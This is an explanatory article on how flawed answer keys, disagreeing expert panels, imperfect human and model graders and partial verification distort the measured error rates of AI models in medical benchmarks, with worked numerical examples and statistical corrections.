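If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, the faulty key more than doubles the measured error rate of the 5% model. If the model repeats some of the key's mistakes, the key can make it look better than it is. Suppose the model makes five mistakes in 100 questions, and four match the key's. The evaluator records the one remaining mistake, plus the three questions on which the model was right and the key was wrong. The measured error rate is 4%, which is lower than the model's true 5% and the 7% that a perfect model would get. A model could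 learn a key's mistakes by training on the published questions and answers, or on old textbooks with the same outdated advice.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 7% of two-option questions, independently of the model's mistakes. Reducing the model's true error rate from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of its mistakes, but the apparent rate drops by less than a third, from 11.3% to 7.9%. The model was right on nearly nine-tenths of the questions still counted as errors. With more than two options, the model and the key can both be wrong but give different answers, which also counts as an error. If their wrong answers are spread randomly across the three wrong options of a four-option question, the apparent rate for the 5% model is 11.5%.

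Sensitivity can suffer much more when the condition is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated studies in which a language model reads radiology reports and its labels serve as the reference standard. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and the labels are right for all of these but wrong for 10% of the other 900. The labels then mark 190 scans as diseased. A perfect diagnostic model finds only the 100 real cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for labels with 95% specificity, but the same calculation then gives 69%.)

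Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated how much a model's measured performance depends on the overlap between its mistakes and the mistakes in the labels. In one example, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 62% if the overlap is as small as possible, and above 80% if it is as large as possible.

### What audits of medical benchmarks have found

Physicians who recheck medical benchmarks find some questions that nobody could answer. The physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found a question about a heart tracing that the benchmark didn't include, and another whose four options were just "A", "B", "C" and "D". Other questions can be answered, but the answer key is wrong. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students removed a question about which nerve is associated with chewing. The key gave the glossopharyngeal nerve,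 but the trigeminal nerve controls the chewing muscles.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much errors in the answer key changed models' results on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. For the original key, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and a script calculated the answer. In one case, GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin value for albumin. In another, the script counted part of a coma score twice. A third question required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

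The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers five times, with web search and a code tool, and kept those on which the runs largely agreed. By this standard, at least 27% of the 1,047 original test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers, in most cases without seeing the original or recalculated answer. Their answers matched the original key 10 times and the recalculated key 37 times.

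On the 887 questions with new answers, four leading models had error rates of about 31% to 38% against the original key. Their error rates were 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the new key, so about half or more of their apparent errors came from the original key. That estimate depends on the new key, which is mostly the work of an AI model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way. Only one physician worked on each of the 50 disputed answers, and those answers were too unusual to show how accurate either key is overall.

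Stinard (2026) found an even larger share of faulty reference answers in *ClinicalBench*, a test of questions about hospital records. Software generated most of the test's reference answers. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 questions and judged 56% of the reference answers defective. In eight questions elsewhere in the audit trail, the reference answer attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

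Stinard had also built the system under test, so two outside physicians also rated its answers. On 50 questions where the two agreed, the system beat a model without access to the records by 22 percentage points. Its lead had been 39.5 points on 362 questions scored by automatic keyword matching against the reference answers. The different questions may explain part of the difference between the two leads, but the physicians' figure is more credible because it doesn't depend on the faulty reference answers or the person who wrote them.

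Exam benchmarks seem to have more reliable answer keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, and all twelve missed the same 107. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In each case, either the key was incorrect or the models made the same mistake.

The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys to 612 questions. It flagged 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed, 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that every model got right. Removing the 125 flagged questions raised scores by 2 to 3 points and did not change the models' ranking. Claude considered 22 of the flagged keys plainly wrong and three outdated. It judged that the other 100 questions were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. No physician checked these judgements,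 and Claude may share mistakes with the models that missed the questions.

Physicians' audits can also be hard to interpret. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 difficult exam questions without seeing the key. When their assessments conflicted with the key, the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or doctors trained in Britain practised differently from what the American exam expected. But auditors who see the key may talk themselves into accepting it. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a compromise for MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions. American primary care doctors first judged whether a question lacked important information, and only then saw the key.

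### When experts disagree

A panel of experts can also be an uncertain standard, because its members often disagree. OpenAI's HealthBench has the largest public set of such judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's developers reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and about the same between physicians and an AI grader. They must have measured agreement differently, because the physicians in the 2026 analysis agreed on 77.5% of cases.

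Disagreement of this size makes a low error rate hard to interpret. A model that made judgements exactly like those of a typical HealthBench physician would have an "error rate" of about 22.5% when compared with another physician. A model with a rate of 20% on such a task might be as good as the physicians, and a difference between 20% and 18% might not reflect any difference in medical ability.

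Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors would barely reduce the variation in decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the doctor's identity explained 2.4% of that variation and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from some combination of the particular case, how a particular doctor reacted to it, and day-to-day inconsistency, which the data can't separate.

Clearer cases could reduce disagreement a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

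Agreement statistics can mislead as well. Simple percentage agreement is high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people exceed the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In HealthBench, physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). If every case had two graders, agreement of 77.5% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.36.

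Kappa can also mislead by being low when reviewers agree on almost everything. Two physicians reviewed each of Hisada and colleagues' 1,020 Japanese scoring criteria and agreed on 93.7% of them, but kappa was close to zero. At least one reviewer flagged a problem with 65 criteria, but both flagged only about one, which is roughly the overlap expected if each had flagged 33 at random. The low kappa shows that the reviewers did not find the same problems, not that the criteria were bad. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would have caught a faulty criterion. When the same physicians judged a model's answers, they agreed less often (75.6%), but kappa was higher (0.51) because both verdicts were common.

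Neither statistic shows that the experts are right. Two doctors who learned the same outdated rule will agree perfectly.

### Choosing a panel and settling its disagreements

The choice of experts can change the error rate. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* cites a study in which the measured accuracy of an AI system depended heavily on which pathologists were on the panel. The experts' independence also matters. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) criticises a study in which six of the ten experts who rated ChatGPT's answers had also co-written the study.

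Panel members should form their opinions before they see the model's answer or each other's. Garcia and colleagues recommend blinding and structured forms for this reason, though they warn that expert panels are slow and expensive. Blinding is harder to maintain when a second panel settles a dispute. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), senior doctors re-examined the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the original panel, and saw both sets of diagnoses. This let them consider a disease the first panel had overlooked, but a persuasive answer from the models could also have swayed them. Re-examining only disputed cases also leaves uncorrected any mistakes that the panel and the models share.

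A panel can settle disagreements by discussion, by majority vote or by asking another expert. Discussion can bring out a fact that one doctor missed, but the panel may simply defer to its most senior member. A vote avoids that but hides how close the decision was. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that 94% accuracy against majority labels does not mean the model is right about the patient 94% of the time.

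Researchers can also use the panel to measure how often a doctor would be "wrong" by the same standard. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged whether a model's answers met a list of criteria. The researchers then compared each physician's judgements with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. Assessing an automated system the same way shows whether it performs within the doctors' range. Without this step, a reader cannot tell whether an error rate of 15% is poor or about as good as the standard allows.

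### Accepting more than one answer

When experts reasonably disagree, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single right answer. Suppose ten doctors read about a patient with a painful, swollen leg. Seven recommend a clinic visit today and three recommend the emergency department. If a model recommends the emergency department, its answer is a complete error when scored against the majority opinion, but correct if the evaluator accepts any answer that one of the doctors gave. The evaluator could also score the answer by the share of doctors who gave it, so the model would get 0.3 of a point, or 0.7 of an error.

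How a study resolves disagreement between experts can affect a large share of cases. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists labelled independently. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all five agreed that it was present in 32 X-rays and absent in 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the set. A majority vote gives each of these a definite label, including those decided three to two.

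*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports that experts often differ more from each other than the models differ from the experts' consensus. It proposes measures that compare the model with the range of expert opinions. This is fairer to a model that gives a sensible minority answer, but each additional expert can only widen the range, so the error rate tends to fall as the panel grows, and one eccentric doctor can make a dangerous answer acceptable. Requiring support from at least two experts would reduce that risk. Weighting each answer by the share of experts who gave it avoids the problem of the eccentric doctor, but then even a perfect model has an error rate above zero, because no single answer gets full credit when the panel is split.

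A range of acceptable answers is suitable for a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot's advice is defensible. A single answer key is simpler for comparing two models on cases with a clear answer, and the evaluator can separately report the cases on which experts disagree.

### When the answer helps to define the standard

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, radiologists scored 108 out of 108 when classifying breast scans by how suspicious they looked, because the radiologist's own classification was the reference standard. The three models scored between 50% and 65%, which measures only how often they agreed with the radiologist. The researchers call the comparison "structurally circular".

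Scoring both the radiologists and the models against the laboratory diagnosis for the same 108 patients gives a fairer comparison. The models still did worse at judging whether the disease was benign or malignant, with error rates of 19% to 25%, but the radiologists were no longer perfect, with an error rate of 8.3%. The radiologists did slightly worse at naming the exact disease, with an error rate of 39.8% compared with 32% to 36% for the models. That reversal is probably an artefact of the scoring, which counted a report as wrong if it gave only a level of suspicion, even though that is often all a radiologist needs to write.

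Incorporation bias is more direct when the model's own output helps form the reference standard. One study in the review by Adiniaev and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 could extract the results of memory tests from medical notes. The researchers used GPT-4's output, after people had corrected it, as the right answers. Any GPT-4 mistake that the correctors missed counted as correct, and a correct answer from LLaMA-2 then counted as an error.

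Suppose two models each get 15 of 100 notes wrong, and correctors create the reference answers by editing the first model's output. If they overlook five of its mistakes, its apparent error rate falls to 10%. If the second model got those five notes right, those five answers are marked wrong and its apparent error rate rises to 20%, twice the first model's, even though the two models are equally accurate.

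In the actual study, GPT-4 was 83% to 90% accurate and LLaMA-2 was 68% to 75% accurate. For this bias alone to produce a gap of 15 points between equal models, the correctors would have had to overlook mistakes in at least 7.5% of the notes. That seems high for such a simple task, so GPT-4 was probably better, but by less than the measured gap.

The bias is harder to detect when AI drafts the standard and experts approve it. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria of Hisada and colleagues. Specialists adopted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. The drafts may have been good, or the specialists may have accepted plausible text they wouldn't have written themselves. Evaluators can test this by having experts label some cases without help. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* includes breast pathology labels from readers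 who saw an algorithm's suggestions and from readers who did not.

### Estimating accuracy without a right answer

When no acceptable reference standard exists, statisticians can estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. They treat the patient's true condition as an unobserved category, or latent class. Hui and Walter proposed a widely used version of this method in 1980, according to *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025).

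Their method applies two tests to two groups of patients with different prevalence. It has six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence in each group. Each group's two-by-two table of results supplies three independent proportions, so there are also six known quantities. Like the corrections for an imperfect reference standard, the calculation assumes that the tests err independently among patients with the same true condition.

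With three tests, one group is enough. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the general formula. If *p* is the prevalence and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, the share of patients who test positive on all three is:

*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ × *Se*₃ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *Sp*₃)

The first part covers patients who have the condition and the second covers those who don't. Similar equations describe the other seven patterns of results. The eight proportions must add up to 1, which leaves seven independent ones to estimate seven unknowns.

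The method can work for AI systems. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) used it to estimate the error rates of two conventional classifiers and compared the estimates with the true rates. For one classifier, both estimates were within about 3 percentage points of the true rates. For the other, one estimate was 31% when the true rate was 21%.

It can fail badly when the tests share mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. A doctor identifies all of them and raises no false alarms, while two language models miss the same 40.

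| Model A | Model B | Doctor | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | 160 |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | Emergency | 40 |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 800 |

Suppose the doctor is perfect and both models miss 20% of emergencies, but the models always agree with each other. If their mistakes are independent, as the method assumes, the only explanation that fits is that neither makes any. The method therefore estimates that there were 160 emergencies, that both models are perfect, and that the doctor raised 40 false alarms.

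Language models are especially likely to violate the assumption of independence, because they learn from much of the same text. On the 94 exam questions where at least eight of twelve models chose the same answer against the key, some of the agreement may reflect shared mistakes, even if many of the keys were wrong. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent, and voting among them can increase the error rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted 78.6% of wrong answers as right. Even if its mistakes were independent across runs, a majority vote of five runs would accept about 93% of wrong answers.

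Newer latent class models allow for shared mistakes, but this adds unknowns. With three tests and one group of patients, the basic version already uses all the available information, so researchers must either add tests or assume how strongly the mistakes are related. Any such assumption affects the results. It helps to include a test that fails for different reasons, such as a blood test alongside two language models. Confirming the diagnosis in a random sample of patients helps more, because it shows directly whether the language models miss the same patients.

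## Grading free-text answers

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader, either a person or a model, has to decide whether a free-text answer matches it, and graders make mistakes. Suppose the key says appendicitis and the model being tested writes, "This could be an inflamed appendix, but a stomach bug is more likely." The grader has to decide whether to accept an answer that mentions the right disease but calls another more likely.

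Grading works like a diagnostic test in which the target condition is an error. The grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Its false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it marks wrong, or 100% minus its specificity. The measured error rate combines the two:

apparent error rate = true error rate × sensitivity + (1 − true error rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

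| True error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| 40% | 28.0% | 3.0% | 31.0% |

This grader overstates error rates below about 14% and understates higher ones. At about 14%, its two kinds of mistake cancel out. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are, so when a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, its apparent rate falls by less than half.

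### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often the grader is wrong can undo the distortion. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it by rearranging the equation above:

true error rate = (apparent error rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

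For an apparent rate of 11.5%, the correction gives 0.065 / 0.65, which is the true rate of 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose the same correction for language models that grade other models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use "sensitivity" for the share of right answers that the grader accepts, so readers have to swap the labels before comparing figures.

The correction divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false alarm rate, which makes it unstable when the gap is small. Suppose a weak grader catches 30% of errors and flags 20% of right answers. If the true error rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 21% on average. If chance pushes the measured rate up to 23%, the corrected rate is 30%, and if chance pushes it down to 19%, the corrected rate is −10%. The same two-point change would move the better grader's corrected rate by only about three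 points. A grader that flags right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, so its verdicts contain no information about the error rate.

Impossible results also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a model that checked AI recommendations against product and film catalogues. For the films, the grader's specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a grader with a sensitivity of roughly 20% flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and the formula can't recover an error rate when nothing is flagged.

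### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators usually estimate a grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from a small sample that people have labelled. Suppose people label 200 answers and find 20 errors and 180 correct answers. The grader caught 14 of the errors and wrongly flagged nine of the correct answers. These counts again give a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true sensitivity from about 48% to 85%. The grader then marks 1,000 new answers and flags 11.5% of them. If both rates are treated as known, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 7% to 13%. Including the uncertainty in those rates widens it to about 4% to 16%.

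The 200 human labels give a more precise estimate on their own. If they come from a random sample, they give an error rate of 10%, with an interval from about 6% to 14%. Lee and colleagues found the same with seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark on which people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, using the human labels to score the test answers directly would have given a more precise result than using them to correct the grader. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

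Evaluators can also combine human labels with the grader's output. Prediction-powered inference starts with the error rate in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the grader's rate on the full set and its rate on that sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives the adjustment less weight when the grader is weak (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*), and uses only the human labels when the grader is useless.

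*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used simulation to estimate the uncertainty in a rate adjusted with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Its grader identified pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers randomly redrew these counts and the sample of papers 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected rate each time. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval.

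Widening the confidence interval without correcting the estimate is less satisfactory. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* used Llama-3-70B to grade diagnoses for radiology case reports, and accounted for the grader's inaccuracy in its confidence intervals. The grader classified 123 of 140 answers correctly, but that figure doesn't show whether its mistakes raised or lowered the measured error rate. The rate would be about 12 percentage points too low if all 17 mistakes were wrong answers marked correct, and about 12 points too high if all were correct answers marked wrong.

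### Which errors model graders miss

Researchers can measure how well a grader catches errors by planting them in answers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench conversations and had another model make altered copies, each with one new error. GPT-4.1 then scored the originals and the copies against HealthBench's criteria. The last column of the table gives the chance that the original scored higher, with ties counted as half, so 50% means the scores did not separate the two versions.

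| Planted error | Error lowered the score | Same score | Error raised the score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 84.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 77.4% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 59.3% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 54.1% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 51.8% |
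| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 51.6% |

Clinicians reviewed nine altered answers of each type, with two reviewers per answer, and every reviewer thought the wrong doses and thresholds could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dose error scored about the same as the safe original.

Much of the problem seems to come from the criteria. When Farrow and colleagues regraded a set of the answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result. A doctor writing criteria for a conversation about chest pain can foresee that a good answer will send the patient to hospital, but can't list every wrong number that a bad answer might contain. A separate experiment with known wrong answers supports this explanation. When criteria named specific facts instead of using general terms such as "medically accurate", separation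 rose from 58% to 79% for a small grader, Qwen3-14B, and from 79% to 83% for GPT-4.1.

HealthBench graders award points instead of marking answers right or wrong, so these percentages aren't quite sensitivities. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Still, a tied score means a potentially harmful error had no effect on the result.

Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this check caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. If most were false alarms, the detection rate would be only about 22 points higher than the false-alarm rate, which is too small a gap for a stable correction.

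Graders also miscount errors when an answer contains several. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders' counts of significant errors in chest X-ray reports with experts' counts. Most graders counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more than six. A grader that catches 70% of errors and adds 1.8 false ones to every report would produce this pattern, counting 3.2 errors where there are two and 10.2 where there are twelve. Such a grader understates the difference between a good reporting system and a bad one. But some of the pattern may come from the experts, who probably overcounted errors in some of the reports with the highest human counts.

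When the researchers planted errors in other reports, the graders found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions whenever a report had more than one.

The choice of grader can matter even more than the type of error. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as graders of German hospital documents. The models caught between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors in letters to cancer patients, depending on the model and its instructions. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, caught the smallest share. The grader that caught the largest share agreed least with the experts overall, presumably because it raised many false alarms.

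### Why validation has to cover each type of error

A single agreement figure can hide these failures when errors are rare. Most graders in the German study agreed well with the experts on the patient letters (median chance-corrected agreement was about 0.84), but some missed most of the errors.

A grader's overall sensitivity is also an average over types of error, so it changes with the mix of errors a model makes. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong treatments and 20% of wrong doses, and flags 5% of right answers. Two models each have a true error rate of 10%. Four-fifths of model A's errors are wrong treatments and the rest are wrong doses, while model B has the reverse mix. The measured error rate would be 12.1% for model A and 7.9% for model B.

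| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's sensitivity | 76% | 34% |
| Apparent error rate | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Corrected with model A's sensitivity | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Correcting for a grader's errors can widen a false difference between two models if the evaluator measures the grader's sensitivity on one model and applies it to the other. Fiedler found this with two models that answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two graders put it about 12 points behind. Both graders were much less reliable on Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same figures for grader reliability increased the false gap to 22 points with one grader and 33 with the other. Evaluators who compare models therefore need human labels for each model's answers.

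Published validations vary greatly in strength. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with clinicians in 23 to 26 of 30 assessments, depending on which quality they were scoring. But the assessments covered only ten cases, and scores counted as agreeing if they were within two points of each other on a ten-point scale. Two people choosing whole-number scores from 1 to 10 at random would agree 44% of the time by that rule.

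*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* gives stronger evidence in favour of model graders. When a model and physicians sorted answers to patients' real questions about surgery into four categories, they agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. The researchers attribute this partly to a clearly defined framework. With agreement this high, the grader is unlikely to distort the overall error rate much, though it could still consistently miss a rare type of error.

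Agreement rates for each type of error are more useful than a single overall rate. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which covers medical calculations, a model grader generally agreed with experts more often than non-experts did. But for misinterpretations of clinical information, it agreed with the experts 76.1% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the non-experts. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) calibrated its grader separately for each criterion, using physicians' ratings of 110 cases, and kept another 190 cases for the evaluation.

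A random sample of answers will contain too few rare errors to measure how often a grader catches them. An evaluator can insert more of these errors, such as wrong doses, to measure the grader's sensitivity, and use unaltered answers verified as correct to measure false alarms.

### When the grader shares the model's blind spots

Planted errors can't reveal every weakness in a grader. A model that has learned an outdated dose will state it confidently, and a grader that learned the same dose from similar text will accept it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and an unrelated grader would catch 70 of them. If a related grader has learned the same wrong information behind 30 of those 70, it will catch only 40. If both graders also flag 5% of the correct answers as wrong, the apparent error rate falls from 11.5% with the unrelated grader to 8.5% with the related one. Improving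 the prompt or running the grader several times may not help, because the grader will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Errors planted by another model are unlikely to match the errors the tested model makes itself, so a grader could do well on the planted errors and still miss the tested model's own. To detect this problem, experts have to label a sample of the tested model's unaltered answers, including answers that the grader accepted. A detailed answer key reduces the risk because the grader can check the dose against the key instead of relying on what it learned in training.

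Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and listed shared failures among the main risks of model graders. They also warned that graders may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, whichever answer comes first, and the output of related models. They suggested hiding which model wrote each answer, randomising the order of answers, controlling length, and repeating the grading or combining several graders.

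Pakull and colleagues measured two of these preferences by showing graders pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Reversing the order changed 17% to 34% of the verdicts, depending on the grader. For all six graders, changed verdicts moved towards the model's summary more often than towards the human one. In a comparison between doctors and a language model, this preference for the model's text could make the model look better than it is.

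### Human graders

Human graders also miss errors and flag correct answers, so the same equation applies to them. With several graders, the measured error rate depends on how the evaluator combines their verdicts. Suppose three doctors each catch 70% of errors and flag 5% of correct answers, their mistakes are independent, and the true error rate is 10%.

| An answer counts as wrong if | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Apparent error rate |
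|---|---|---|---|
| All three doctors flag it | 34.3% | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| At least two flag it | 78.4% | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| At least one flags it | 97.3% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

A majority vote is better than a single doctor on both measures, but only if the doctors usually make different mistakes. Counting an answer as wrong when any one doctor marks it wrong makes sense if a missed error would be dangerous and someone will recheck the flagged answers. Without that recheck, the measured error rate is more than double the true rate.

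The errors that graders report depend on their instructions. Farrow and colleagues asked their clinicians whether each planted error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A doctor said that an invented citation in one answer could, because false evidence might persuade the patient to have a hair transplant, but a physiotherapist disagreed because the answer already explained the risks and benefits. Half of the ratings of invented evidence were "yes". The clinicians would probably have agreed much more and reported a higher error rate if they had been asked to flag anything untrue.

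Graders can also differ in how strictly they apply the same instructions. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), three medical students marked 100 answers about hospital records. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.287, mainly because one of them, a first-year student, was consistently stricter. The students matched the majority verdict on 80% to 89% of answers, but these figures are inflated because each student's own vote counted towards the majority. Practising first on cases with agreed answers can make graders more consistent.

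Like the experts on a reference panel, human graders should work independently of each other and of any model grader. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the model grader's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. The model grader then seems more accurate than it is, and any correction that uses those labels will be too small.

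Blinding graders to the source of an answer matters most when a study compares models with doctors. A grader who distrusts AI may look harder for errors in the model's answers, and so catch more real errors but also flag more correct statements than in the doctors' answers. Removing names may not be enough to hide the source. The experts in the German study agreed almost perfectly on which discharge summaries a person had written, so the style probably revealed the source. Putting all answers into the same format helps, but someone has to check that the reformatting didn't add or remove errors.

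Grader fatigue can also look like a difference between models. If doctors grade one model's answers in the morning and another's late in the evening, the second model may benefit from their tiredness. Mixing the answers in random order spreads this effect evenly across the models, and including some answers twice shows whether a grader's standard has changed.

Length and tone can affect human graders as well as model graders, since a long, courteous answer may seem more competent than a blunt one. An evaluator can test for this by writing two versions of an answer with the same wrong dose, one curt and one warm and detailed, and giving each to half of the graders. If fewer graders notice the wrong dose in the warm version, the study will underestimate the error rate of any model that writes that way.

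## Checking only some of the outputs

Doctors take a long time to grade every answer, so evaluators often ask them to check only the answers that look suspicious. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. An automatic screen flags 170 answers, 80 of them wrong and 90 correct.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged, none checked | 20 | 810 | 830 |

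If doctors check only the flagged answers, and judge each one correctly, they find 80 errors and the hospital reports an error rate of 8% instead of 10%. The screen also appears to catch every error, because nobody read the 830 unflagged answers, which contain the other 20. This is partial verification, and it causes bias here because the screen's results determine which answers the doctors check.

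The size of the bias depends on how many of the errors the screen catches. A screen that caught only 20 of the 100 errors would lead to a reported rate of 2%, so a hospital with a poor screen would seem to have a better chatbot. Dividing by the number of checked answers instead would overstate the error rate, since 80 errors in 170 checked answers is 47%.

Checking flagged answers is still an efficient way to find errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that claims disputed by an automatic judge were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen claims, and recommends sending the disputed claims to human reviewers. A single run missed about half of the detectable hallucinations, so the paper recommends three runs where catching errors matters. A hospital that followed this advice might report more errors than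 before, even if its chatbot had not changed.

### Estimating the errors nobody looked for

To estimate the true rate, the hospital can have doctors check a random tenth of the unflagged answers. These 83 answers will contain about two errors. Each checked answer represents ten unflagged ones, so the two errors count as 20. This brings the total to 100 errors and the error rate to 10%.

This weighting is the Begg and Greenes correction, applied to chatbot answers instead of patients:

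estimated errors = flagged answers × share wrong among those checked + unflagged answers × share wrong among those checked

Here that gives 170 × 80/170 + 830 × 2/83 = 100. The doctors can also skip some of the flagged answers, as long as they choose which ones at random.

The estimate is very uncertain when the doctors find only a few errors among the unflagged answers. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 people, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. It is normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find five cancers. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After the correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%, but the corrected sensitivity depends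 heavily on the five people who had cancer despite a normal scan.

| Cancers among the 40 people with a normal scan and a biopsy | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

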